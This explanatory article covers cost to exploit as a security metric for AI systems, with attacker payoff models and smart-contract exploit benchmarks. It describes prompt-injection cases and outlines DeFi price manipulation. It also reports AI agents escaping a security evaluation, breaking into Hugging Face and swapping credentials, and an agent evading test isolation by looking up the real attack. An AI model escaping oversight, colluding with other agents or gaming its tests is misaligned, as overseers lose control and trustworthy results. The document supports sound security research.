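# Cost to exploit as a security metric for AI systems, and the rational attacker it assumes

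## What it means to state security as a price

Cost to exploit states the security of a system as a price, the amount someone must spend to break it. For an AI system, that price is usually in dollars of model usage. Almost anyone can afford a two-dollar attack, but a $200,000 attack requires both the money and a reason to expect more than that in return. Security engineers wanted such a number for ordinary software for decades and mostly failed to get one, but it has become much easier to produce for AI systems.

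### The terms

A large language model is a program that continues a text one piece, or token, at a time. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Companies that sell access to a model charge a published price per million tokens, both for those the customer sends and for those the model returns. An AI agent is a language model running in software that gives it tools to read mail, search the web, run code or make payments, and the model chooses which action to take next. One task can take an agent dozens of steps. Each step usually resends most of the earlier text, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps.

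People attack AI systems mainly with words. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Prompt injection places instructions in content that an agent reads while doing its job. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an email telling the agent to forward the whole inbox. The victim is the agent's user, who never sees the line.

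Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Human specialists used to do most of it by hand, but automated attackers now do much of the work. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that devise an attack, run it, read the reply and try again. Testers have mostly reported an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of attack goals) that succeed under the test's rules. This rate doesn't measure cost, so an attempt against a system with a 5 percent rate might cost a cent or a thousand dollars.

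Two projects from 2026 report the monetary cost of an attack instead. The company Fabraix published *ACE* (zachdotai, 2026), which introduced Adversarial Cost to Exploit (ACE), a measure of what an autonomous adversary must spend on tokens to breach an agent. The research organisation FAR.AI publishes a leaderboard that puts a dollar figure on jailbreaks.

### Four parameters

The cost to exploit a system is what an attacker must spend to achieve a given breach with a given method. Two such costs can be compared only if the system, breach, method and unit are stated for both.

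In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, an online shop's customer-service agent can issue refunds, and an automated attacker tries to get one that the shop does not owe. The attacker succeeds on average after 40 conversations of 50,000 tokens each, or 2 million tokens in total. At $3 per million tokens, the cost to exploit is $6.

- *System.* The shop adds a filter that screens each message before the agent acts on it. The same attacker now needs 400 conversations, and the figure is $60. The model has not changed at all, which is why "the system" has to cover the filters, tools and instructions around a model as well as the model.
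- *Breach.* The attacker wants a confidential discount code, which the agent gives up after 10 conversations. The figure is $1.50.
- *Method.* A human tester at $50 an hour needs two hours for the refund, so the figure is $100. Someone who copies a working attack from a forum pays a few cents.
- *Unit.* The model's vendor halves its prices. The attack still takes 2 million tokens, but it costs $3.

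A published figure gives the cost for the attacker that the testers happened to use, and a cleverer attacker may pay less. The shop's $6 is therefore evidence that the agent can be broken for $6, but not that $6 is the lowest possible cost.

### Damage, likelihood and the victim's bill

The cost of a breach doesn't measure the damage it does, so someone deciding what to protect needs to know both. Tricking a chatbot into writing a rude poem may take an afternoon and harm nobody, while an agent with access to a payroll system might hand over everyone's bank details at the first request.

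Likelihood is also separate from cost. For software flaws, a well-known measure of likelihood is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given publicly catalogued flaw within thirty days. The security blogger dyb, in *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, calls this a demand signal because it follows what attackers chose to target, what defenders observed, and whether attack code is already public. The score can fall as cost rises. A common bug with free attack code is cheap to use and sees mass exploitation, so it scores high. A chain of flaws that takes over a phone without any action by its owner sells for millions, and buyers save it for selected targets, so by dyb's account it scores near zero. dyb quotes no scores for the two cases, but the reasoning does not depend on them. A company that ranks its flaws by EPSS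 learns which ones are popular with attackers, but not what it would cost someone to attack that company in particular. The two measures are still related, because low cost is one reason an attack becomes popular.

Confusion is most likely with attacks meant to run up the victim's usage bill, because their harm is also measured in dollars of tokens. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, files these attacks under "unbounded consumption". SC Media reports that the category rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications to sixth in the 2026 list. In a simulation by the security firm Forcepoint, a research agent with no limits read a poisoned source that kept proposing further subtopics, and it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with a call budget and an automatic cut-off stopped after one call, at a cost of $0.02.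 Forcepoint chose both the 500-call cap and the price of two cents per call, so an attack on a live agent could cost the victim far more. In OWASP's example, the cost of each turn in a long conversation rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, and no single request is large enough to trip a rate limit.

Those sums are the owner's loss. The attacker's cost is the cost of planting the poisoned page, which may be only a few minutes' work. In another variant, which Forcepoint calls denial of wallet, the attacker sends a flood of requests through a stolen access key, and the victim pays for every token. A cost-to-exploit figure for such an attack would count what the attacker spent to get the key.

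### From cipher keys to commercial software

Cryptographers have long priced attacks. They call the effort needed to defeat a cipher its work factor. For an attack that tries every key, they divide the number of keys by the machine's speed to get the time needed, then work out what the machine would cost. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did this for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government had just adopted. It has 2⁵⁶ keys, about 72 quadrillion. A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would try them all in about twenty hours, and Diffie and Hellman put its price at roughly $20 million. By 1998 hardware was so much cheaper that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a slower machine for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours.

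This calculation is hard to do for software. Someone breaking a cipher has a known number of keys to try, but someone attacking a word processor is looking for a mistake that may not exist, and nobody can say beforehand how long the search will take. In the early 2000s, Stuart Schechter proposed letting a market set the price. The best-known attempt to measure the difficulty directly came from Peiter Zatko, a hacker better known as Mudge, and Sarah Zatko, a former mathematician at the US National Security Agency. They founded a non-profit, the Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL), and presented its work in August 2016 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

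The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Measuring Adversary Costs to Exploit Commercial Software* (2016) describes the method as a codified version of the rules of thumb attackers use to tell hard targets from soft ones, and promises first results from over 100,000 applications on Windows, Linux and OS X. The subtitle of a companion talk, CITL's *CYBER -ITL- A501(c)3 Corporation*, states the aim more exactly: risk "as a measurement of workload imposed upon the adversary".

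The lab actually computed a score from 0 to 100. According to The Intercept's *A Famed Hacker Is Grading Thousands of Programs* (2016), the lab's algorithms checked a program's compiled code against a list of more than 300 items. They looked for protective features such as address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which shuffles a program's memory so that an attacker cannot predict where things are. They also counted signs of trouble, such as tangled logic and calls to functions that programmers often misuse. Of three browsers, Chrome scored best and Firefox, which had ASLR switched off, scored worst. A second stage used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of data to see whether it crashes. The Zatkos wanted to show, with 90 percent accuracy, that low checklist scores were associated with real flaws.

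So the lab measured features that ought to raise an attacker's cost, but it never measured that cost in hours or dollars and could not say how much the features added to it. CITL acknowledged this in a January 2017 status report, where it asked how many points out of 100 ASLR should be worth and held back the first official scores until it had a better answer. It also warned readers not to compare scores between operating systems, because each offers its own protections. It likened a perfect score to a car with seat belts and air bags, which don't guarantee that the car is safe.

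Near the end of 2017, how the lab's scores related to security was still an open question. *How risky is the software you use*, a talk by Carstens and Thompson, the lab's acting director and its lead engineer, stated it mathematically. Let *P*(*h*, *k*) be the probability that *h* units of fuzzing, on a program drawn at random, turn up no more than *k* distinct crashes. The lab wanted to find observable features *M* for which this probability stays high among programs that have them, even when *h* is exponentially large compared with *k*. This condition amounts to a work factor for software, measured in units of fuzzing. Carstens said nobody had yet answered the empirical question of which features meet it. The one encouraging sign he offered was that the lab's ranking of browsers roughly matched the prices of exploits on the underground market, which he called a coincidence that might mean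 something. When a listener objected that a security score means little without a threat model, a statement of who attacks and how, Carstens agreed, but defended the scores as a lowest common denominator of the likely threats.

The metric never became a standard. According to dyb, it was presented in conference talks but never peer reviewed, and the lab stopped after producing a good study of home routers and releasing its analysis software in May 2021. The later work had already moved away from attackers' costs. *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (Schneier, 2019) summarises a CITL study that checked device firmware for secure coding practices and found that updates removed protective features more often than they added them. This is useful to know about manufacturers, but it doesn't show how much it would cost to break into a router. If dyb is right, the gap extends beyond this project,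 because essentially no peer-reviewed work shows how much any standard protection, including ASLR, multiplies an attacker's labour.

### Why tokens made the counting easier

The Zatkos had no unit for measuring an attacker's effort. A skilled person's hours are hard to compare with a novice's, few attackers record their hours, and most of the effort goes into dead ends that leave no trace. When a language model does the attacking, the vendor meters the tokens used on dead ends as well as those used on the successful attempt. dyb lists three advantages of tokens: they are metered, their prices are public, and they cover the whole operation from the first probe to the last.

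In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, for example, AI agents searched 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money, for previously unknown flaws. Here the AI was attacking ordinary code rather than being attacked, but the cost is calculated the same way. The agent running on GPT-5 found two new flaws for a total of $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract searched and $1,738 per flaw found. The cost per flaw includes the searches that found nothing.

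Measuring cost also shows how much a success rate depends on the budget. dyb cites results on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9 percent under a limit of $2 per vulnerability, and 66.7 percent with thirty trials per task, at about $45. By July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) was listing the effort or cost of an attack among the things the next generation of hacking benchmarks needs to measure.

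dyb also counts tokens as comparable across vendors, which is too generous. Vendors cut text into tokens differently and charge very different prices for them, so a comparison has to go through dollars, and a figure in dollars is only good for the price list of its day. The meter misses some costs altogether, too. It runs only while the model does, and the weeks that an engineer may have spent on building the automated attacker never appear on the bill.

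## The rational attacker: when an attack pays

An attack that costs $25 is worth making for someone who stands to gain $1,000 but not for someone who stands to gain $10. Predicting attacks from a cost figure therefore also requires an account of who might attack and what they would gain. The usual account comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It assumes a rational attacker, who chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The attacker can also leave the system alone, which has a payoff of zero.

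### One attempt, then many

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and brings the attacker a gain *V* when it does. It costs *c* whether or not it works. It also carries a probability *q* of a penalty *F*, such as a closed account or a fine. The expected payoff of the attempt is

*pV* − *c* − *qF*

and the attempt pays when this is above zero.

Most people who attack AI systems can try again after a failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what came before, the expected number of attempts, *A*, is easy to find. The attacker makes one attempt for certain, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and leaves them where they started. Hence *A* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*A*, which gives *A* = 1/*p*. The expected spend until the first success is *c*/*p*, and expected penalties add *qF*/*p*. The break-even value, the gain at which the expected payoff is zero, is therefore

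(*c* + *qF*) / *p*.

With a success probability of 2 percent and a cost of $0.50 per attempt, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average and spends $25. If each attempt also carries a 5 percent chance that the vendor closes the attacker's account, and a new account costs $10, the expected penalty adds $0.50 per attempt and doubles the break-even value to $50. A filter that halved the success rate would also double the break-even value.

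The $25 is an average, and individual costs vary widely. About half of all attackers would succeed within 35 attempts, for $17.50 or less, while one in ten would still not have succeeded after 114 attempts and $57. An attacker who knows *p* has no reason to stop during a run of failures, because the attempt after fifty failures is as likely to succeed as the first.

But automated attackers can learn from their failures, and then their attempts are no longer independent. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in a security evaluation when they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda points out that the agents left each other credentials and techniques on an improvised message board. One flaw let an agent read files, including the source code where it found the next flaw.

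lucavauda prefers to model an attack as a chain of steps. The probabilities of clearing the steps multiply, so each hard step that a defender adds divides the risk. But this is only true of cost if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. Take three steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success at $0.50 per try. An attacker who has to start again after every failure needs 1,110 tries on average, which cost $555. An attacker who keeps the ground already gained needs ten tries per step, or $15 in all. Anything that wipes out an attacker's progress, such as replacing stolen credentials, could be worth more here than a fourth step.

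If one of the steps is impossible, no number of attempts will be enough, but an outside observer can't easily tell an impossible step from a hard one.

### When the attacker doesn't know whether the system can be broken

For example, an attacker might think there is a 50 percent chance that a system can be broken at all. If it can, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. Success is worth $100, an attempt costs $0.50, and there are no penalties.

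Each failure is evidence that the system cannot be broken. A breakable system survives *n* attempts with probability 0.9ⁿ, and an unbreakable one survives them for certain. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's belief that the system is breakable after *n* failures is

(0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5) = 0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ).

The expected gain from the next attempt is this belief times 10 percent times $100.

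| Failures so far | Belief that the system is breakable | Expected gain from the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5.00 |
| 10 | 25.9% | $2.59 |
| 20 | 10.8% | $1.08 |
| 27 | 5.50% | $0.55 |
| 28 | 4.97% | $0.497 |

Another attempt is worth slightly more than it costs after 27 failures but slightly less after 28, so the attacker gives up then. Further failures could only lower the attacker's belief that the system is breakable. The attacker loses at most $14 and, if the system is breakable, gets in before giving up about 95 percent of the time. Taking into account the possibility that the system is not breakable, the plan has an expected payoff of about $38, so it is worth starting.

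In general, this attacker stops once the belief falls below *c*/(*pV*), which here is 5 percent. Modest increases in cost do little to deter them. If the defender doubles the price of an attempt to $1, the attacker gives up after 21 failures instead of 28. The price has to exceed $5 to prevent even the first attempt. An attacker who knew that the system was breakable would keep going at any price up to $10, so in this example doubt halves the price needed to deter an attack.

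Doubt about whether a system is breakable can also deter people from an attack that would have paid. Suppose a breakable system fails on only 1 percent of attempts. For an attacker who gives even odds that the system is breakable, the first attempt has an expected gain of $0.50, the same as its cost, so the attacker has no reason to begin. Someone who knew that the system was breakable would expect to spend $50 for a gain of $100. Attackers may therefore leave a system alone because they don't know it is breakable, and one public report of a breach would bring attacks. An unbreakable system, on the other hand, will still draw attempts from every newcomer who gives it even odds of being breakable.

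### Many targets

Developing an attack is often the expensive part, and the attacker can then use it on other targets for little more. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe this with what they call a toy model. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. If the one-time cost is *K* and each target brings in *m* after its own costs, an attack on *N* targets is worth

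*Nm* − *K*

and it pays once *N* exceeds *K*/*m*.

Suppose an attack costs $14,000 to develop. Each target yields $50 on average and costs $1 to attack, a net gain of $49, so the attacker recovers the development cost at the 286th target. The first breach costs $14,001, but the average cost over 10,000 targets is $2.40 per target, so anyone reporting a cost to exploit for such an attack has to say which of the two they mean.

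A defender can raise either cost. Doubling the one-time cost to $28,000 means the attacker needs 572 targets to break even. Raising the per-target cost from $1 to $26 has nearly the same effect, at 584 targets. But if the per-target cost reaches $50, the attack won't pay at any number of targets. Raising the one-time cost can't do this as long as the attacker can find more targets. Fixing the flaw quickly also helps, because an attacker who has reached only 200 targets by then has lost money.

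Carlini and colleagues use their model to explain why criminals have mostly left obscure software alone. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Language models could change this by cutting the one-time cost of developing an exploit. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the source code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, including three severe ones.

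The run cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the hours spent checking. Carlini and colleagues concluded that this was still too expensive for criminals. Companies with millions of users were paying an average reward of $501 for reports of the same class of flaw, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users would be worth far less. That conclusion depends on 2025 models and prices.

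Carlini and colleagues argue that the cost per target matters just as much. Attackers have traditionally had to choose between a generic attack on many people and a tailored attack on a few, because tailoring took human labour. In one test, the researchers had a model control a bank's website through a script like one an attacker might inject. The model made 11 clicks and 7 text entries to wire $500 to an address the researchers had chosen, using about a million tokens, which cost $3. The researchers simulated the injection themselves, and the real bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient. But for an attacker who already has an exploitable flaw, $3 per victim leaves plenty of room for profit.

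Unreliable models also hurt these attackers less than they hurt ordinary businesses. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10 percent of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10 percent of the potential value.

### The defender moves first

The owner of a system usually chooses its defences before anyone attacks, and the attacker then responds to them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits before its rival does. The defender solves the game backwards, first working out how a rational attacker would respond to each possible defence and then choosing a defence with those responses in mind.

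Each defence costs the owner money and determines the attacker's *p*, *c*, *q* and *F*. In the simplest form of the problem, the owner looks for the cheapest defence for which (*c* + *qF*)/*p* exceeds *V*. The table continues the earlier example, with invented prices for the defences.

| Defence | Yearly cost to the owner | Attacker's break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $25 |
| Account checks (5% chance per attempt of losing a $10 account) | $1,000 | $50 |
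| A filter that halves the success rate | $3,000 | $50 |
| Account checks and filter | $4,000 | $100 |

If a breach is worth $40 to the attacker, the owner should buy the account checks. If it is worth $80, the owner needs both measures. At $150, nothing on the list will deter the attack. The filter alone is never the best choice, although it would look like the only effective measure in a test that reported only attack success rates.

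Deterrence may also cost more than it saves. An owner who would lose $600 a year to attacks does better to accept the loss than to spend $1,000 preventing it. The owner therefore needs to minimise the cost of the defence plus the expected damage. The damage has to be estimated separately, because the owner's loss may differ from the attacker's gain. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates the difference with a face-recognition system that guards a secure building. The owner may want to avoid every mistake, but an intruder gains only if the system mistakes them for someone who has access.

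Goodfellow also explains why the order of moves matters so much in machine learning. When the attacker has to go first, the defender can train a model on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender goes first, the attacker can adapt to the defence, which Goodfellow gives as the main reason the problem remained unsolved. To use the table above, the owner therefore has to know the filter's success rate against an adaptive attack, one that changes based on how the filter responded to earlier attempts. A rate measured on last year's attacks would make the filter look better than it is.

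Attackers can also learn a fixed defence's threshold and stay just below it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game in which the two sides choose at the same time. The attacker picks a pattern of behaviour with a given reward, keeps the reward even if caught, and incurs a fixed penalty if detected. One example is malware in an app store, whose makers have already earned money by the time the store removes it, but lose the chance of future attacks. In the payoff formula, *p* is 1, so only *qF* can deter the attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender should flag behaviour whose reward to the attacker exceeds a threshold, and should choose that threshold at random from a small set so that the attacker cannot rely on any one of them.

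### From spam filters to attack trees

Machine learning researchers first worked out models of this kind for spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who can disguise messages at a cost. The filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word for and against a message being spam. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the spammer would gain. This is the payoff formula with success certain and no penalty, so the condition is *V* > *c*.

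In experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a spam message that got through was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss. The ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The researchers then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best strategy, and it missed 93.

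That recovery depended on generous assumptions. Dalvi and colleagues chose the 20 and the 1 themselves, and they let each side know the other's costs and gains, which they admitted was unlikely in practice. When they had the two sides take repeated turns, the game never settled. Words the spammer added to look innocent soon became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they looked innocent again.

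Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker has to find out how it works by sending test messages and seeing which ones it blocks. They also gave a formal definition of the quantity that a cost-to-exploit figure tries to capture. The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier is the lowest cost among all the inputs that it accepts as harmless:

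MAC(*f*, *a*) = min *a*(*x*), over all *x* with *f*(*x*) = 0

Here *f* is the classifier, *f*(*x*) = 0 means it lets the input *x* through, and *a*(*x*) is what the attacker gives up by using *x* instead of their ideal message.

Lowd and Meek proved that, for a family of simple filters, an attacker can find a message costing at most twice this minimum with a manageable number of test messages. They then tested the attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker came within 17 percent of the minimum, and the worst result was 50 percent above it. These figures exclude runs in which the search never started: 16.3 percent of runs against one filter and 27.6 percent against the other.

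The cost *a*(*x*) covers only the changes to the message, and Lowd and Meek counted the test messages separately. Against the naive Bayes filter, an attacker choosing from 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 test messages to find a disguise of 23 changed words. With only the 1,000 most common words to choose from, the attacker needed a median of 25,000 test messages, but the disguise took 34 changes. The attacker runs the search only once, but every copy of the spam carries the changes. A spammer would therefore prefer the longer search for a huge mailing and the shorter search for a small one.

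In 2006 Ahto Buldas and colleagues extended this reasoning from a single route of attack to whole organisations in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the different ways of reaching it, and each of those into steps. They gave the steps costs, success probabilities and expected penalties. The costs add up and the probabilities multiply when the attacker needs every step. If any one route is enough, the attacker takes the one with the highest payoff. A rational attacker will not attack the organisation if even that payoff is negative.

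Suppose that a fraudulent refund from an online shop is worth $1,000. An attacker could email a prompt injection to the shop's AI agent. Getting the email past a filter costs $2 and works half the time, and making the agent obey costs $3 and works 10 percent of the time. The attack therefore costs $5 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of $45. The attacker could instead bribe an employee for $300, with a 60 percent chance of success and an expected penalty of $400. The expected payoff of bribery is −$100, so the attacker targets the agent. If the shop cuts the agent's rate of obedience to 1 percent, the expected payoff of prompt injection drops to zero and the attacker has no reason to try either route. But if the expected penalty for bribery were only $200, bribery would have an expected payoff of $100, and improving the agent would not make the shop safe. The cost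 to exploit an AI system is therefore a poor measure of the security of the organisation that uses it, unless the other ways in are at least as unattractive to an attacker.

By 2021 the targets were neural networks that classify images, and the attacks were adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, complained that researchers tested defences as if attacks cost nothing and either every image or no image were an attack. In their game each side's utility has three parts:

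utility = −initial costs − ongoing costs + total reward

The initial costs include studying the target and buying hardware, and the ongoing costs grow with the number of images attacked. Only a failed attempt brings a penalty. In the notation used above, an attempt then pays when

*p* > (*c* + *F*) / (*V* + *F*).

If success is worth $100, an attempt costs $0.50 and each failure costs another $10, the attacker needs a success rate above 9.5 percent to profit. Without the penalty, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. Samsinger and colleagues expect it to be close to zero in practice, because most attacks of this type go unpunished and computing is cheap compared with the reward. A rational attacker would then attack even with a slight chance of success.

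The initial costs do not appear in that condition because Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker has paid them whether or not an attack follows. In the model of Carlini and colleagues, the same kind of cost determines whether an attack happens at all, because the attacker is still deciding whether to develop one. The attacker in Samsinger and colleagues' model already has an attack in hand. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum is in that position too, but never paid to develop the attack, so a large development cost does not deter them.

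Defending has a downside in this game too, because it can make a network less accurate on ordinary images. In one well-known case, training a network to resist adversarial examples lowered that accuracy from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. Samsinger and colleagues calculate that the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall as long as fewer than about 17 percent of the images are attacks. A rational owner might therefore leave the network undefended even if everyone who can attack it does.

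### Four premises behind "no attack"

A high cost-to-exploit figure invites the conclusion that the cost exceeds the gain, so nobody will attack. The conclusion follows if four premises hold.

1. *Attackers weigh cost against gain.* Carlini and colleagues limit their model to people who attack for money, and they point out that curiosity, ideology and national security have also motivated attacks. The formula can still describe such people if *V* stands for whatever the result is worth to them, but this value may be very high and has no market price. Whether real attackers make the comparison at all is a question for evidence.

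2. *The gain can be bounded.* The defender needs an upper limit on *V* that covers every likely attacker, since the one with the most to gain is the hardest to deter. If the same attack works elsewhere, the limit has to include the gains from all the other targets, even though their owners are strangers to the defender.

3. *The measured cost is that of the cheapest attack.* Lowd and Meek could calculate the true minimum for their spam filters and check how close an attacker came to it. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so the measured cost may be well above the minimum.

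4. *The cost stays valid while the system is in use.* Attackers find new methods and share them, and computing gets cheaper. Carlini and colleagues report that over three years the price of a given level of language-model performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900. If *p* and the number of tokens per attempt stayed the same, an attack that costs $25 today would, after another such fall, cost somewhere between $2.78 and 3 cents.

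## Measuring what an attack is worth to the attacker

A vendor's bill shows what an attacker spent on tokens, but no similar record shows what the attacker gained. The gain, *V* in the payoff formula, depends on factors outside the test, such as what the attacker can do with the result, who would buy it, how much there is to take that day, and whether someone else gets there first. One attacker may make thousands of dollars from a breach while another makes nothing from the same breach, even if both paid the same amount to carry it out.

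### Gain and loss

The victim's loss can be very different from *V*, so it is a poor substitute even though it is usually easier to estimate. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) describes a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let any user delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned it. Suppose that rebuilding a project costs the customer $20,000 (a made-up figure). Anyone who used $20,000 as *V* would expect attacks at any cost below that, but an ordinary thief would not spend a dollar, because deleting the project gives the thief nothing to sell. A competitor might pay to have the project deleted, but how much depends on the competitor's business, not on the cost of rebuilding.

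An attacker's gain is closest to the victim's loss when the attacker steals money, because the stolen money moves from one account to another. Most attempts to measure gain have therefore used smart contracts.

### Contracts with the money in plain view

The code and holdings of a smart contract are often public, so a researcher can copy the blockchain to a private machine, let an agent attack the copy, and measure the takings from the agent's balance. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method to build SCONE-bench in 2025, in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had 60 minutes per contract and had to gain at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. The researchers converted the takings into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real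 theft.

Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Xiao and colleagues call this revenue and say they cannot calculate the profit, because they chose contracts already known to be vulnerable. A real attacker would also have to pay to search all the sound ones. The models may also have read about many of the real thefts in training. The three best models took up to $4.6 million from 19 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Two of those contracts accounted for 92 percent of the money, leaving an average of about $22,000 for each of the other 17.

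The same flaw can be worth different amounts to different attackers. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one contract, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from it because it drained every pool of money the flaw exposed. An attack success rate would count both as equal successes.

The amount taken depended on how much money the contract held at the time and had little to do with how complicated the code was. Among 48 contracts exploited in 2025, Xiao and colleagues found that their measures of complexity had correlations of −0.02 to −0.10 with the amount taken, and one fairly simple contract lost $104 million. A defender can therefore use the balance as an upper limit on the gain from theft, without knowing anything about the flaw.

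To measure profit, the researchers needed contracts that nobody had already identified as vulnerable, so they ran the scan of 2,849 recent contracts described earlier. The GPT-5 agent found two flaws that would have brought in $3,694. The scan cost $3,476 in fees, or $1.22 per contract, so the net gain would have been $218, or $109 per exploit.

That is a return of about 6 percent. Xiao and colleagues claimed on this basis that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible, but small changes would have turned the profit into a loss. Four and a half hours of human work at $50 an hour would have wiped out the profit. The larger of the two flaws was worth about $2,500, so finding only that one would have meant a loss. If similar batches contain two findable flaws on average, scattered at random, about 41 percent of scans would find one or none.

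The date mattered even more. In June, when the market for the first contract's token held more money, exploiting its flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000, over five times the cost of the whole scan. Competition also mattered. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to drain about $1,000, and an independent rescuer recovered the money exposed by the first. An attacker a week later would have paid the same fees and earned nothing.

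Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit dropped by 70.2 percent. If the cost of a scan fell by the same proportion, it would be about $1,036, and the scan would net $2,658. But the drop was measured only on successful exploits, and most of the scan's cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing. An attacker could reduce that cost by screening out unpromising contracts first.

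The rarer flaws are, the more an attacker also needs to gain from each one. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculated that if 0.1 percent of contracts are vulnerable, scanning becomes profitable for attackers at an exploit value of $6,000 and for defenders at $60,000. Someone who reports flaws for a reward of a tenth of the money at risk would face exactly this tenfold gap, and would lose money on some searches that are profitable for a thief.

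### From a flaw to a profit

A contract's balance is only an upper limit on what an attack is worth, because an attacker may find the flaw and still fail to get the money out. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 thefts that took place after the release of every model they used, so no model could have read about them in training. Each agent worked without hints on a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack, and had to make a net profit. Five agents tried all 22 cases, and all 110 attempts failed. In a separate test, the best agent identified 65 percent of the flaws. On EVMBench, a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners built largely on older published audits, the best agent exploited 72.2 percent of a curated set of flaws.

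In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* (2026), Daejun Park and Matt Gleason of the investment firm a16z crypto looked more closely at where such attempts fail. They used 20 past cases of price manipulation in decentralised finance (DeFi), the trading and lending services that run on smart contracts. Some lending contracts value a borrower's collateral at its current price on a particular exchange. An attacker can take out a very large loan that lasts for a single transaction, use it to push that price up, borrow against the inflated collateral, and repay the first loan.

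The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, made a profit of more than $100 in 10 of the 20 cases. Park and Gleason then found that it had looked up the real attacker's transaction and worked from that. They had given it access to a website for looking up source code, and the site also listed transactions from after the date of the test. Once they blocked this route, the agent succeeded in 2 cases. With written guidance that they had derived from the same 20 attacks, it succeeded in 14.

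Isolating the test environment took more than one try. In a version that was supposed to be isolated, an agent reset its local copy of the blockchain to a later date, read the real attack there, restored the copy to its earlier date, and wrote a working exploit. A measured gain can therefore be too high because the test environment leaks the answer.

The measured value can also be too low because the agent misjudges what it stands to gain. In every failed case, the agent had found the flaw. In one, it had also found the right strategy but gave up because it underestimated the profit. Park and Gleason first set the success threshold at $10,000, and the agent often decided that this was out of reach, even when the real damage had exceeded $1 million. When they lowered the threshold to $100, the agent kept going longer and succeeded more often. An attacker acts on an estimate of *V*, so a low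 estimate can protect a system until another attacker makes a better one.

*CyberChainBench* (2026) reports much better results for attackers. On 200 past cases, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million and scored 0.44, where 1 means matching the original attacker's profit. But only 86 of the benchmark's 541 cases date from 2025 or later, so many of the others may have been in the models' training data. In the recorded runs, agents typically made no money over a long series of calls, tried a small test transaction, and then took nearly everything within the next few calls. A tester who stops a run at a fixed budget may therefore record zero gain for an attack that was about to succeed.

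Newer models may have narrowed the gap between finding a flaw and profiting from it. Anthropic has since run Claude Mythos Preview on an updated SCONE-bench and reports that it outperformed every other model tested.

### An opponent that learns from profit alone

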